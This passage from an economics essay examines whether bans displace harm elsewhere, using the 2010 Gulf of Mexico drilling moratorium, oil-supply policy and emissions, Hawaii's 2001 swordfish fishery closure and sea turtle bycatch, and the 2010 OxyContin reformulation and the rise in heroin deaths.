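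Rig operators and contractors explained to the agencies why they had stayed. Most oil companies had leased their rigs for long periods and had to keep paying for them, so the owners still had an income. Skilled crews would have been expensive to replace, and many owners put them to work on maintenance and upgrades. Officials had also said that the halt might end early, which made it sensible to wait before sending a rig across an ocean. Long contracts at first helped keep rigs in the Gulf, just as Smith expected them to keep rigs abroad once they had left. But the firms warned that they could not keep this up through a longer halt.

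The agencies estimated that about 2,000 of the 9,700 rig workers had lost their jobs or left the region, and that the halt would temporarily reduce total Gulf Coast employment by up to 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. The estimate of total job losses depends heavily on judgement. Spending on drilling fell by an estimated $1.8 billion, and the agencies normally assume one lost job for every $92,136, which gives almost 20,000. They counted only 40 to 60 percent of that total, because firms are reluctant to dismiss people during a temporary halt and because spending on the cleanup was creating other work. Both reasons are good, but the agencies admitted that they did not know how large the reduction should be. Without it, their estimate would have been close to some of the forecasts they were disputing.

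### Jobs in the oil parishes

Aldy (2014), in *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, tested the predictions against employers' records. He compared inland counties in the five Gulf states with five Louisiana parishes (the state's name for counties) that provide most of the support for offshore drilling. His method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in employment in the inland counties from the change in the oil parishes. It assumes that employment in both places would have followed the same path without the spill and the moratorium, as it very nearly did from January to April 2010.

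Employment in the oil parishes was 1.2 percent higher than expected from the comparison (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 2.0 percent), a difference of about 3,000 jobs. Wages were about 2 percent higher. The wage gain held up in almost every check, but the employment gain disappeared when Aldy extended the data back to 2008 to allow for seasonal patterns, and again when he replaced the inland Gulf counties with counties from the rest of the United States. The safest reading is that total employment in the oil parishes did not fall.

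The halt may still have eliminated jobs. The same parishes were at the centre of a cleanup on which BP had spent nearly $10 billion by mid-September, and BP paid boat owners $1,200 to $3,000 a day to help. If a rig worker lost his job and a neighbour found one skimming oil, Aldy's figures would show no change. The cleanup could easily have hidden the halt's effect. BP said that it had spent over $8 billion on the response in the first three months of the halt, while the agencies estimated that spending on deepwater drilling fell by about $1 billion over the same period.

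Job losses on the Florida coast south of the Panhandle suggest how much the cleanup helped employment elsewhere. The area lost tourists who feared oil on the beaches but got very little cleanup work, and employment fell by 2.7 percent, about 50,000 jobs.

Aldy also compared the oil parishes with the rest of coastal Louisiana. Both had the spill and the cleanup, but the halt mainly affected the oil parishes. Some versions of his model suggested that the halt had added jobs and others that it had removed them. He thought the cleanup had probably been more intense in the oil parishes and that the halt had done little economic damage. As evidence that the damage was small, he cited a $100 million fund that BP had set up for rig workers who lost their jobs. Its first round of grants went to only 347 people, fewer than two rigs employ.

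Aldy's main employment data stop in October 2010, when the halt ended, but drilling remained slow for much longer. International Business Times' *Oil firms hurt by Gulf spill welcome back drill rigs* cites a 2012 survey of about 100 small oil and gas firms in Louisiana, half of which had let workers go in the previous two years. The forecasts of immediate collapse were wrong, but some job losses may have come too late for Aldy to measure.

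### The rigs that left later

Drilling did not restart when the halt ended. Regulators would not approve a new deepwater well until the company showed it had the equipment to contain a blowout, and that equipment was not ready. They approved the first permits only in late February 2011, according to *Gulf activity picks up the pace post-Macondo* (Greenberg, 2012). Seven deepwater rigs were working when the halt ended in October 2010, ten at the end of February 2011 and 24 a year later. Shell had usually waited about 50 days between submitting a plan and receiving a permit, but the average was about 200 days for the rigs it had under contract when the halt ended. People in the industry called this period the "permitorium".

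More rigs left while they waited. Reuters' *FACTBOX-Deepwater rigs moved out of the Gulf of Mexico* (2011) lists eight that had moved or were about to, bound for Egypt, West Africa, French Guiana, the Mediterranean, Brazil and Vietnam. Four of the moves date from the halt and four came later. Only one rig had returned by June 2011. *Gulf Drilling* (Green, 2011), written for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby, gives the highest count. It reports that by the end of September 2011, 11 rigs had left and one had returned, and the Gulf had 21 floating rigs instead of 33. These figures do not quite add up, and the institute was campaigning for faster permits at the time, but the Reuters list makes a total of about 11 believable.

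Smith was therefore right that rigs signing contracts abroad would tend to stay away, and that a six-month halt would become a much longer interruption. But he expected the Gulf to remain short of rigs for five or six years, and it recovered in less than three. In late 2012, McCulley's *Gulf deeps on track for 'new normal'* reported a forecast of about 37 active floating rigs by the end of the year, the most in five years. Beaubouef's *Gulf drilling rebounds to pre-Macondo levels* (2013) counted 37 under contract in April 2013.

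Of nine rigs that Greenberg expected to start work in the Gulf in 2012 and 2013, eight were newly built. Oil companies had been ordering deepwater rigs since before the spill, and Breaking Energy's *Oil companies clamoring for ultra deepwater rigs* (2012) puts the ultra-deepwater fleet at 65 in 2009 and an expected 136 by the end of 2012. With the fleet growing that fast and oil prices high, the 11 lost rigs were easy to replace. A region that loses specialized equipment when nobody is building more could wait much longer for replacements.

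If each rig counts as one unit of drilling, the displacement rate was at most about one-third. Drilling elsewhere would then have had to be more than three times as dangerous as in the Gulf for the halt to increase the worldwide risk of a blowout. The real displacement rate may have been lower, since a rig that moved to Brazil may have taken work that another rig would have done. Nobody in this debate seems to have measured how dangerous drilling was off Egypt or Angola. The same rigs had worked in the Gulf, which makes a threefold difference less likely, but local regulators and spill-response teams may have been much less prepared.

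### Safety rules and containment equipment

Companies could still drill most of the wells later that they did not drill in 2010. If they had done so under the same rules and with the same equipment, the moratorium would have postponed most of the danger instead of removing it. Its lasting benefit therefore depends on how the rules and equipment changed before drilling resumed.

Regulators issued the first new safety requirements on 8 June, less than two weeks after the halt began, and wrote parts of them into the drilling rule that appeared in the Federal Register (2010) on 14 October. The Department of the Interior's *Salazar Announces Regulations to Strengthen Drilling Safety Reduce Risk of Human Error* describes two rules, one on drilling and one on workplace safety. Companies had to meet stricter standards for designing and cementing wells, for training, and for blowout preventers, the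 heavy valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. They also had to plan for hazards at each stage of drilling. When the department ended the halt, its *Decision Memorandum* required each company's chief executive to certify that the company was complying with the regulations.

Containment took longer. Oil companies developed two systems, one through a non-profit that ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell founded and BP later joined, and the other through a firm called Helix. The non-profit's first system included a device that could be lowered onto a leaking well to shut it or send the oil up to ships. BP had spent weeks in 2010 trying one method after another to stop its leak, so having this equipment ready was a real improvement. The companies had a strong reason to hurry because they could not get permits without this equipment.

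Not all of this required a halt. According to BSEE, the bureau that took over offshore safety, the containment requirement became a regulation only in April 2016, years after drilling had resumed. The government could probably have written the 2010 rules without stopping the rigs too. But the halt did prevent companies from starting new deepwater wells under the old rules in the meantime, and the permit requirement kept most rigs idle until they had containment equipment. It is hard to say how much this reduced the chance of another disaster, because blowouts on this scale, like severe reactor accidents, are very rare.

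### From rigs to barrels

The halt delayed some oil production. The agencies expected the Gulf to produce about 31,000 fewer barrels a day at the end of 2010 and 82,000 fewer in 2011, less than a thousandth of world output. Oil stocks were high and producers elsewhere had spare capacity, so they could easily have supplied the difference from existing wells. If they did, nearly all the missing oil was replaced, but little of the danger moved elsewhere, because it came from drilling new deepwater wells.

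Most of oil's harm to the climate comes from burning it, so a limit on production helps only if people burn less in total. In *Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2026), Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues studied 84 reforms of oil taxes between 2000 and 2019. These taxes on output or revenue make some oil not worth extracting, so they work as a partial halt. The data cover about 98 percent of world oil production. Because many oil companies operate in several countries, the researchers could compare what the same company did where a government changed its tax and where it did not. This helps to separate the effect of the tax from anything else happening to the company.

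When the tax rose by one percentage point, companies spent 2.6 percent less on exploration and discovered less oil. Output from conventional fields did not change, because physical constraints largely determine how fast a drilled well produces. Output from shale and other unconventional sources did respond in the short term. The researchers found no evidence that companies had moved their exploration to other countries. Rigs did move after the Gulf halt, perhaps because a moratorium leaves expensive equipment idle, while a tax only makes the least profitable projects unattractive.

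Displacement through the oil price is harder to find because every producer in the world faces the same price. To estimate it, Ahlvik and colleagues put their results into a model of the oil market up to 2100. They compared the effects of raising taxes on oil production by 20 percentage points in all countries with the effects of raising them only in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States, Canada and Norway.

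When only the OECD limited oil production, extra production elsewhere cancelled 16 to 37 percent of its emission cuts in the first five years. At first, most producers outside the group could expand only their unconventional output. Later they found and developed new fields, and by the end of the century their extra production cancelled 58 to 82 percent of the cuts. Over the whole period, it cancelled 47 to 73 percent. The low figure assumes that buyers cut back by 0.5 percent when the price rises by 1 percent, and the high figure assumes that they cut back by 0.2 percent.

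Even at the high end of the displacement estimates, the surcharge reduced emissions, though displacement took away much of the benefit of acting alone. Depending on how buyers responded, the surcharge prevented 54 to 107 billion tons of CO₂ by 2100, after subtracting the extra production elsewhere, or about two-thirds of what a worldwide surcharge would achieve. The gap is smaller than one might expect from the displacement figures because a worldwide surcharge raises the oil price further, which encourages some production even in the countries that impose it.

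This conclusion depends partly on how the researchers counted emissions. They included the CO₂ from burning oil but not the emissions from extracting and refining it, and they assumed that every barrel contains the same amount of carbon. The relative harm of the replacement oil is then 1, so a displacement rate below 1 can never cause a backfire. They also left out natural gas and consumers' growing ability to find substitutes for oil. They thought the true benefit could therefore be larger than they estimated, and the displacement smaller.

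### How dirty the replacement oil is

Prest and colleagues accounted for differences between oils, using data on 586 oil and gas fields that include emissions from the well to the final use of the fuel. They estimated that withholding a barrel reduces total emissions by roughly 40 to 50 percent of that barrel's own emissions.

How much a halt in oil production reduces emissions depends partly on which oil replaces the lost output. A barrel from the Canadian oil sands causes about 650 kilograms of emissions, measured as CO₂. Halting its production reduces global emissions by about 280 kilograms if the replacement comes from other oil sands, and by about 350 if it comes from a random mix of the world's fields, weighted by production. The first figure implies a displacement rate of about 0.57. At that rate, the second figure implies that the average replacement barrel causes about 80 percent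 of the emissions of the oil sands barrel. Displacement is the same in both cases, but the reduction is a quarter larger when the replacement oil is cleaner.

At a displacement rate of 0.57, total emissions would rise only if the replacement oil were more than about 1.75 times as dirty as the withheld oil. To see how likely this was, Prest and colleagues ran 1.53 million simulations with different plausible values for buyers' and sellers' responses and for each kind of oil's emissions. Total emissions fell in nearly 99 percent of them. The exceptions tended to be cases where a much dirtier oil, such as oil from oil sands, replaced a clean, light oil. The researchers considered this unlikely because other light oil is a more natural replacement.

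The 99 percent figure measures how robust the result is across the values they chose. It is not the chance that a real policy would work, because the published estimates behind those values could all be wrong in the same direction. Ahlvik and colleagues found similar displacement rates, but they also took the response of buyers from earlier research, so the agreement is less reassuring than it would be between two fully independent measurements.

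### Limiting production and consumption together

A government can prevent displacement through the oil price by cutting consumption as much as production, because the price then stays where it was.

The invented market from earlier, in which rivals replaced 6 of every 10 units withheld, shows the effect:

| Policy | Price | Fall in total consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold 10 barrels of supply | Rises | 4 barrels |
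| Remove 10 barrels of demand | Falls | 6 barrels |
| Do both | Unchanged | 10 barrels |

Removing only demand saves 6 barrels because people elsewhere use 4 more. In this example, limiting both supply and demand saves exactly as much as the two policies would save separately, but the result no longer depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to the price. A government that only withholds 10 barrels might save 2 or 8, and it will never find out which. With matched limits, it saves 10 in either case. Matched limits also don't lead to any replacement production, so the government does not have to worry about how dirty that oil would be.

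A cut in oil consumption can match a new limit on drilling only if it would not have happened anyway. Petrol saved by people who were already going to buy electric cars, for example, does not count. A country that exports most of its oil consumes too little itself to make a matching cut, so it would need an agreement with the countries that buy from it.

Some governments have agreed to limit supply. Ahlvik and colleagues mention the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance, which Denmark and Costa Rica launched in 2021 and whose core members promise to stop issuing new licences and phase out extraction. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Canada, Norway, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates belong to a different forum, which makes no commitment to restrict production. If alliance members only withhold their own oil, those countries can gain by producing more. That gain disappears if members and their customers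 also cut consumption by the same amount, even though none of those big producers has joined.

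## The closure of Hawaii's swordfish fishery

In April 2001 the US government stopped Hawaii's boats from fishing for swordfish because they were also catching endangered sea turtles. Americans went on eating swordfish, and many of the foreign fleets that supplied it caught more turtles per tonne of fish than Hawaii's boats did. Economists who studied the closure concluded that it increased the number of turtles caught worldwide. Their conclusion is plausible, but it depends on which fleets replaced the Hawaiian boats, and the two main studies imply opposite answers for the 2001 closure.

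### A court order and a three-year closure

Swordfish boats in Hawaii use longlines, which are lines of baited hooks up to 100 km long, held up by buoys. They set their hooks less than 100 metres deep, where turtles often feed. This is called shallow-set fishing. Tuna boats set their hooks deeper and catch far fewer turtles.

Many of Hawaii's boats had come from the Atlantic. Almost 100 longliners left the US East Coast for Hawaii in the late 1980s as Atlantic swordfish declined. When the government limited the Atlantic catch in 1991, landings there fell by 46 percent in a year, but the Pacific catch rose enough to keep the national total almost unchanged. By the late 1990s Hawaii produced 42 percent of the US swordfish catch and 19 percent of the fresh swordfish Americans ate, according to *Unintended Consequences* (Rausser, Hamilton and colleagues, 2008; published in *Marine Policy* in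 2009).

The closure followed a lawsuit (Chan and Pan, 2015, *Spillover Effects of Marine Environmental Regulation for Sea Turtle Protection*). A federal court ordered a reduction in the turtle catch, and the National Marine Fisheries Service closed the shallow-set fishery from April 2001 to March 2004. Hawaii's swordfish landings fell from about 3,050 tonnes a year in 1997–2000 to about 250 in 2001–2004. Some boats switched to tuna, and about 20 moved to California. California's total catch did not rise, because other boats there were fishing less.

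The fishery reopened on 2 April 2004, too late for most of that year's season. *Analysis of United States Longline Fishing Regulations and Effects on Sea Turtles* (Swimmer and Gutierrez, 2015) lists the conditions. Every boat had to carry an observer, use wide circular hooks instead of narrower J-shaped ones, and bait them with fish instead of squid. The government limited the number of loggerhead and leatherback turtles the fleet could catch. It also limited the fleet to 2,120 sets a year (a set is one laying of the line), less than half the historical peak.

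### The estimate from American imports

Trade figures alone do not show that foreign swordfish replaced Hawaii's catch. US imports of fresh swordfish averaged 8,633 tonnes a year before the closure and 8,482 during it. But demand was falling, partly because the Food and Drug Administration warned in 2001 that swordfish contained a lot of mercury. Without the closure, imports might have dropped sharply.

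To separate the two effects, Rausser and colleagues compared fresh with frozen swordfish. Hawaii sold only fresh fish, so the closure could not have reduced the supply of frozen fish. During the closure, Americans ate 23 percent less fresh swordfish and 24 percent less frozen. The researchers concluded that weaker demand explained both declines and that foreign fish had replaced everything Hawaii would have sold in that smaller market. Their conclusion assumes the mercury warning put people off fresh and frozen swordfish equally.

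They then built a model of the US swordfish market using annual data from 1990 to 2005, with separate equations for fresh imports from six regions. Only imports from the central eastern Pacific, which includes Panama and Costa Rica, both rose clearly during the closure and responded sensibly to price. The estimated increase was 1,602 tonnes a year (95 percent confidence interval 868 to 2,337).

The turtle estimate is based on 17 measurements from boats in Peru, Ecuador, Panama and Costa Rica, which averaged 2.3 turtles per 1,000 hooks, compared with 0.17 in Hawaii before the closure. At those rates, catching 1,602 tonnes of fish abroad meant about 3,151 turtle interactions a year. An interaction is an encounter with the fishing gear, and many turtles survive it. Hawaiian boats would have had 269 interactions for the same amount of fish, so the paper's headline figure is the difference of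 2,882 a year.

This calculation leaves out part of the closure's benefit. Hawaii's catch fell by about 2,800 tonnes, so the closure also spared the turtles that Hawaiian boats would have caught along with the other 1,200 tonnes. Including those turtles lowers the net increase to about 2,680, which hardly changes the conclusion.

### The estimate from catches at sea

Imports can rise without more fishing, because exporters can send Americans fish they would have sold to someone else. Chan and Pan therefore looked at how much swordfish each country caught in the North and Central Pacific (*Spillover Effects of Environmental Regulation for Sea Turtle Protection*, *Marine Resource Economics*, 2016).

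The foreign catch was already growing in the 1990s. Chan and Pan fitted a straight line to its growth from 1991 to 2000 and extended the line to 2012 as their counterfactual. They tested whether the foreign catch was further above the line in years when the US catch was lower. On average, each tonne less of US catch was associated with 1.01 extra tonnes of foreign catch, a displacement rate of about 1.

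That number is very uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95 percent range of roughly 0.3 to 1.8, which doesn't include possible errors in a trend line drawn through ten points. Factors other than the closure were also increasing the foreign catch, which averaged 5,500 tonnes a year more during the closure than before it, while the US catch fell by only 2,800 tonnes.

Chan and Pan estimated how turtle interactions in the region would have changed in 2012 if Hawaii had returned to its historical peak of 5,500 sets a year, from about 1,400. They assumed that each extra tonne of swordfish from Hawaii would replace a tonne caught by foreign fleets. On that assumption, interactions would have fallen by 11 percent, from 2,270 to 2,010.

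This comparison uses Hawaii's reformed fleet, with its new hooks and bait, so it does not directly measure the effect of closing the old one. By these figures, the foreign fleets caught about 0.08 turtles per tonne of swordfish. The reformed Hawaiian fleet caught about 0.013, but the fleet that the government closed in 2001 had caught about 0.17. On these numbers, the old Hawaiian fleet caught about twice as many turtles per tonne as the foreign fleets that replaced it, so closing it reduced the turtle catch.

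*Spillover Effects of Environmental Regulation for Sea Turtle Protection* (Chan and Pan, 2012), an earlier government memorandum, gives a third set of figures. It used a separate rate of turtle interactions for each country that exported swordfish to the United States, and estimated that the extra 1,281 tonnes Hawaii caught annually after the fishery reopened reduced turtle interactions by 842 to 1,826. This assumes that every extra tonne replaced an imported one and that exporting countries caught that much less.

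Comparing each study's foreign turtle rates with that of the fleet that closed in 2001 gives these results for the net-harm test, where a final figure above 1 means a backfire:

| Source of the estimates | Foreign turtles per tonne | Relative harm | Displacement rate | Displacement × relative harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rausser and colleagues | 1.97 | 11.7 | 0.57 | 6.7 |
| Chan and Pan, 2012 (imports) | 0.67–1.44 | 4.0–8.6 | 1 (assumed) | 4.0–8.6 |
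| Chan and Pan, 2016 (catches) | 0.08 | 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.5 |

The turtle bycatch rates for foreign fleets differ by a factor of about 25, while the displacement rates differ by a factor of less than 2. Most of the disagreement is therefore about which fleets caught the replacement swordfish and how many turtles they caught in the process.

### How well anyone knew the foreign turtle rates

The highest estimate is based on little data. Rausser and colleagues averaged 17 measurements, 16 of which they read off a graph from one series of hook trials. Those 16 ranged from 0 to 3.6 turtles per 1,000 hooks. The other was 16.9, from a 1997 Costa Rican study of nine longline sets. Leaving it out reduces the average from 2.3 to 1.4 and the estimate from 2,882 extra interactions to about 1,660. Relative harm is still about 7, so by this estimate the closure still did more harm than it prevented.

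The stated range for the net effect runs from 59 fewer turtle interactions to 30,680 more. Its two ends come from setting all the uncertain inputs for foreign fishing to their most favourable values, and then to their least favourable. A proper 95 percent interval would be narrower, but the range is wide enough that 2,882 should be treated as a rough estimate.

In both papers, Chan and Pan used separate rates for different countries, which is an improvement. However, when a fleet had no data, they used another fleet's rate, and they warn that some boats fish under other countries' flags.

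The fleets also caught different mixes of turtle species, which total turtle numbers don't show. Hawaii's old fleet caught mostly loggerheads and some leatherbacks, while the Central American fleets probably caught many more turtles of other species. Based on figures in the 2012 memorandum, the Pacific exporters caught about 0.16 loggerheads and leatherbacks combined per tonne, almost the same as Hawaii before the closure. Relative harm for these two species together is therefore about 1, too low for a backfire unless foreign boats replaced all the missing fish. For leatherbacks alone it is about 2.3, which matters because the eastern Pacific population is close to collapse. But these ratios are only a rough check, because the memorandum's species mix for Panama, Ecuador and Costa Rica was a guess based on the relative numbers of female turtles.

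### New fishing or diverted fish

Scorse, Richards and King (2017) argue in *The Market Transfer Effect in the Hawaiian Longline Fishery* that foreign fleets would have caught the extra fish even without the closure. Panama greatly increased its swordfish exports to the United States, selling more than 1,000 tonnes in 2003 and 2004, but its own boats caught only about 225 tonnes a year in the eastern Pacific. The rest probably came from Spanish boats. For reasons unrelated to Hawaii, Spain was expanding its fleet with about $2.4 billion in subsidies between 2000 and 2006, and Europeans were eating more fish because they were afraid of mad cow disease.

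If Spanish boats caught the fish, the turtle estimate is also less reliable. Rausser and colleagues used turtle bycatch rates from Latin American boats, and those rates may not apply to large Spanish longliners in the southeastern Pacific.

Scorse and colleagues also point out that Spain's catch did not fall after Hawaii reopened. It averaged 4,802 tonnes a year during the closure and 8,204 from 2005 to 2013. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a growing fleet can keep growing after it loses some customers. Hawaii also returned at only about half its former catch, so foreign fleets did not lose much of the American market. Their argument that swordfish rarely move between the Hawaiian and Spanish fishing grounds rules out fish spared near Hawaii being caught by Spanish boats instead, but displacement could still have happened through prices.

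If Spanish boats sell swordfish to Americans instead of Europeans, the price in Europe tends to rise, which encourages more fishing. Rausser and colleagues estimated a demand elasticity of about −0.4 for fresh swordfish in the United States. If that holds elsewhere, a supply elasticity of only 0.13 would produce a displacement rate of 0.25, enough for the closure to backfire if the replacement boats were four times as harmful. Catch limits and shrinking stocks could keep the supply response below that, but the diversion of existing catch is probably not enough on its own to rule out a backfire.

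Chan and Pan's maps show the most direct sign of displacement. In 2000 Hawaiian boats dominated swordfish fishing in an area north and west of the islands, and by 2004 foreign boats had taken their place. Spanish subsidies cannot explain this, because Spain's boats fished much further south. But the fleets operating in the North Pacific are the ones whose estimated turtle bycatch rates were below Hawaii's rate before the closure. So although the maps suggest that fishing moved, they give little support to the claim that it became more harmful.

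Groups with a stake in the dispute funded research on both sides. The Hawaii Longline Association paid for the study by Rausser and colleagues, and the environmental law group Earthjustice funded an earlier version of the paper by Scorse and colleagues.

### The new gear and the reopened fishery

The new gear caught far fewer turtles. After the rules changed, the capture rate fell by 83 percent for leatherbacks and 90 percent for loggerheads, while the swordfish catch rate rose by 16 percent, according to *Reducing sea turtle interactions in the Hawaii-based longline swordfish fishery*. These figures are more reliable than those for foreign fleets because every Hawaiian boat had observers aboard. From 2005 to 2012, the Hawaiian fleet averaged 17 turtle interactions a year, about 1 percent of the total in the North and Central Pacific.

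The closure's share of the credit is harder to judge. US government scientists tested the hooks and bait in the Atlantic between 2001 and 2003, and could have done so with Hawaii's fishery open. But boat owners have little reason to change their gear to protect turtles, and the closure gave Hawaii's owners a strong one. It also kept the old gear out of the water until the tests were finished.

If the closure helped the gear spread abroad, that benefit could outweigh the harm from displacement. In trials in Ecuador, Panama and Costa Rica, circular hooks caught turtles at a rate 53 percent lower on average than J-shaped hooks. Since 2010 the commission that manages fishing in the western and central Pacific has required shallow-set swordfish boats to use circular hooks, fish bait or another approved method, which is much weaker than Hawaii's requirement to use both the hooks and the bait. Chan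 and Pan calculated that if every fleet in the North and Central Pacific had matched Hawaii's rate of turtle interactions in 2012, there would have been 1,878 fewer interactions a year, seven times the benefit of returning Hawaii's fishing to its peak. None of these studies estimates how much the closure contributed to the gear's spread.

Hawaii's swordfish industry never fully recovered. The effort limit ended in January 2010, but in 2012 the fleet still made only about a quarter as many sets as at its peak. The turtle limits also stopped fishing for much of 2006 and briefly in 2011. *Turtle Bycatch Mitigation in the Hawaii Longline Fishery* reports that the loggerhead limit triggered the 2006 closure.

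The case against these later closures is stronger than the case against the original one. On Chan and Pan's figures, foreign boats catch about six times as many turtles per tonne of fish as the reformed Hawaiian fleet, so a closure increases the total number of turtles caught if foreign boats replace more than about 16 percent of the lost Hawaiian catch. The limits may still be worth keeping, because the threat of a closure gives Hawaiian crews a reason to avoid turtles.

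## The withdrawal of the original OxyContin pill

When the US drug company Purdue Pharma withdrew the original version of its painkiller OxyContin in August 2010, some of the people who had been misusing it turned to heroin, an illegal drug whose strength buyers cannot know. The US death rate from heroin more than tripled over the next four years, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. The main economic studies conclude that the withdrawal caused much of this rise and did not reduce overdose deaths overall. Critics dispute the conclusion about heroin deaths, and the one about overall deaths is less certain than the studies' summaries suggest.

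### What Purdue changed

OxyContin contains oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine. Purdue introduced it in 1996 as a pill that relieved pain for 12 hours, so each pill held a large dose and released it slowly. Crushing the pill released the whole dose at once, and OxyContin became one of the most widely misused drugs in the United States. By 2010 it was earning more than $3 billion a year.

In April 2010 the Food and Drug Administration approved a new version of OxyContin that was hard to crush or dissolve. Purdue stopped shipping the old pill on 5 August without public notice and began shipping the new one four days later. Patients who took the drug as prescribed got the same pain relief as before.

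This was a product withdrawal rather than a moratorium, since OxyContin stayed on sale with the same oxycodone in it. But within months the withdrawal removed a large supply of an easily misused pill from the whole country, without treating the people who were dependent on it. Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014.

Restrictions on drugs can fail because suppliers adapt or because users do. When the US government restricted chemicals used to make methamphetamine, for example, producers switched to unregulated ones and the effect on prices soon faded. Purdue was the only legal maker of OxyContin and stopped making the old version everywhere at once, so anyone who wanted a replacement had to find a different drug. The case therefore isolates the response of users, as Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) point out in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence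 of Substitutes*.

### Comparing states by earlier misuse

Every state lost the old pill at the same time, so researchers had no unaffected state to use as a comparison. Alpert and colleagues instead compared states by how common misuse had been before the withdrawal. In surveys from 2004 to 2009, the share of people who had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. If the withdrawal pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in states with high misuse, such as Rhode Island.

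Before 2010, a state's rate of OxyContin misuse was almost unrelated to its rate of heroin deaths, and heroin deaths followed similar trends in states with high and low misuse. From 2011, heroin deaths grew faster in states where misuse had been more common. By 2013, each additional percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. A full percentage point is more than the difference in misuse rates between Illinois and Rhode Island. For a more typical difference between states (one standard deviation), the increase was 0.57 deaths per 100,000, about half the average heroin death rate before the withdrawal.

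Misuse also fell by 0.8 points more for each additional point of earlier misuse. Dividing the two effects gives roughly three more heroin deaths in 2013 for every 1,000 fewer people misusing OxyContin.

Alpert and colleagues also estimated the withdrawal's national effect. They calculated that heroin deaths in a state with no OxyContin misuse would have grown by 21 percent between 2010 and 2013, compared with actual national growth of 101 percent. They therefore attribute as much as 80 percent of the growth to the withdrawal. Every state had some OxyContin misuse, so this estimate extrapolates beyond the data and is less certain than the comparison between states.

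The effect on total deaths is harder to measure. Deaths from the group of opioids that includes oxycodone seem to have fallen, while deaths from heroin, and possibly from fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, rose. The estimated effect on deaths from all drug overdoses was a small increase that the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They conclude that switching "completely unraveled the benefits" of the new pill. Their data show no sign of a benefit, but are too noisy to rule out a modest fall or rise in total deaths.

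### Dating the rise in heroin deaths

In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2018; journal version 2019), Evans, Lieber and Power used the data to find when the trend in heroin deaths changed, rather than assuming it changed in August 2010. For each month from 2009 to 2011, they fitted one curve to the heroin death rate before that month and another to the rate after it, then looked for the month where the two curves differed most clearly. The best match was September 2010, the month after the withdrawal. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed a significant downward break in that quarter, so a general change in doctors' prescribing is an unlikely explanation.

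They then divided the states into four groups by whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths had each been above or below the median before the withdrawal. They used heroin deaths as a rough measure of how easy heroin was to buy. Heroin deaths accelerated most in the states where both had been above the median, growing fast enough to double in about a year and a half.

After the withdrawal, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly in states with a lot of oxycodone but little heroin, while their growth did not slow in states with a lot of both. Purdue's nationwide change may therefore have saved lives where users could not easily find heroin, though the evidence for this weakens when the researchers include data from 2013 and 2014.

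Evans and colleagues write in their abstract that a heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented. But in their test for the whole country, they found no statistically clear change in the trend of combined deaths, so they could neither reject nor confirm one-for-one replacement.

### Fewer users without fewer deaths

Evans and colleagues estimate that the number of people misusing opioids of any kind probably fell after 2010, even though deaths did not. This is possible under the net-harm test because heroin is deadlier than pills. They estimate that about 0.15 percent of people who use prescription painkillers recreationally die of an opioid overdose in a given year, compared with 0.5 percent of heroin users. The relative harm of heroin is therefore about 3.3, so total deaths rise if more than about 30 percent of the people who give up pills take up heroin, even if all the others quit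 opioids.

That ratio is probably too high. Many heroin users do not admit their use in surveys, which makes heroin look deadlier per user than it is. The people who switched were also probably heavier users than average, and already more likely to die from pills.

The displacement rate also depends on which users are counted. In a survey of people in treatment for OxyContin misuse, about a third said they had switched to other drugs after the change, and 70 percent of that third had chosen heroin. But among everyone who had used painkillers recreationally in the past year, fewer than 1 percent said they had ever used heroin. Dependent users had a much stronger reason than occasional users to look for an illegal dealer.

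### Other explanations for the rise in heroin deaths

Heroin was already becoming cheaper and easier to find. The price of a pure gram fell from more than $3,000 in 1981 to less than $500 in 2012, after adjusting for inflation, and Mexican suppliers had expanded into suburbs and rural areas. Heroin deaths had been rising slowly since 2007. Some medical researchers therefore argue that the withdrawal was not the main cause of the epidemic.

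The gradual expansion of the heroin market does not explain the sudden break in September 2010, or why deaths rose most where OxyContin misuse had been common. Alpert and colleagues found that changes in heroin prices were unrelated to a state's earlier OxyContin misuse. Evans and colleagues calculated that the small price drop between 2010 and 2012 could account for the rise in deaths only if a 1 percent fall in price increased heroin use by more than 15 percent. Still, the growth of the heroin market probably made the withdrawal much more harmful than it would have been in, say, 1990.

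Fentanyl cannot have started the rise, because it became common in heroin only around 2013. Evans and colleagues therefore left out 2013 and later years from their main comparison of states, and they got similar results for heroin deaths when they included those years.

A crackdown on Florida's pain clinics is a more serious alternative explanation for the rise in heroin deaths. In 2009 a quarter of the country's oxycodone shipments went to Florida, where people from other states travelled to buy pills. But the state took its strongest measures against the clinics in the second half of 2011, a year after heroin deaths began to climb. By the end of 2014, heroin deaths had risen 3.5-fold in states whose residents rarely used the Florida clinics, compared with 4.5-fold in the others. Evans and colleagues conclude that the crackdown could explain at most a quarter of the increase in the states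 whose residents used the clinics more.

The most direct challenge comes from a study of West Virginia, *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments...*, in which Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested which event best matched the shift from prescription to illegal opioids in the state's overdose deaths. The best match was the third quarter of 2011, when total shipments of oxycodone and hydrocodone (another common prescription opioid) began to fall, and the second-best was the OxyContin withdrawal. Most of the tablets shipped to the state were hydrocodone or generic oxycodone, so people who had misused OxyContin had other pills to turn to. The researchers also cite work by Zhang and Guth, who found that most OxyContin users moved to generic oxycodone and that deaths from illegal opioids began rising almost two years after the withdrawal.

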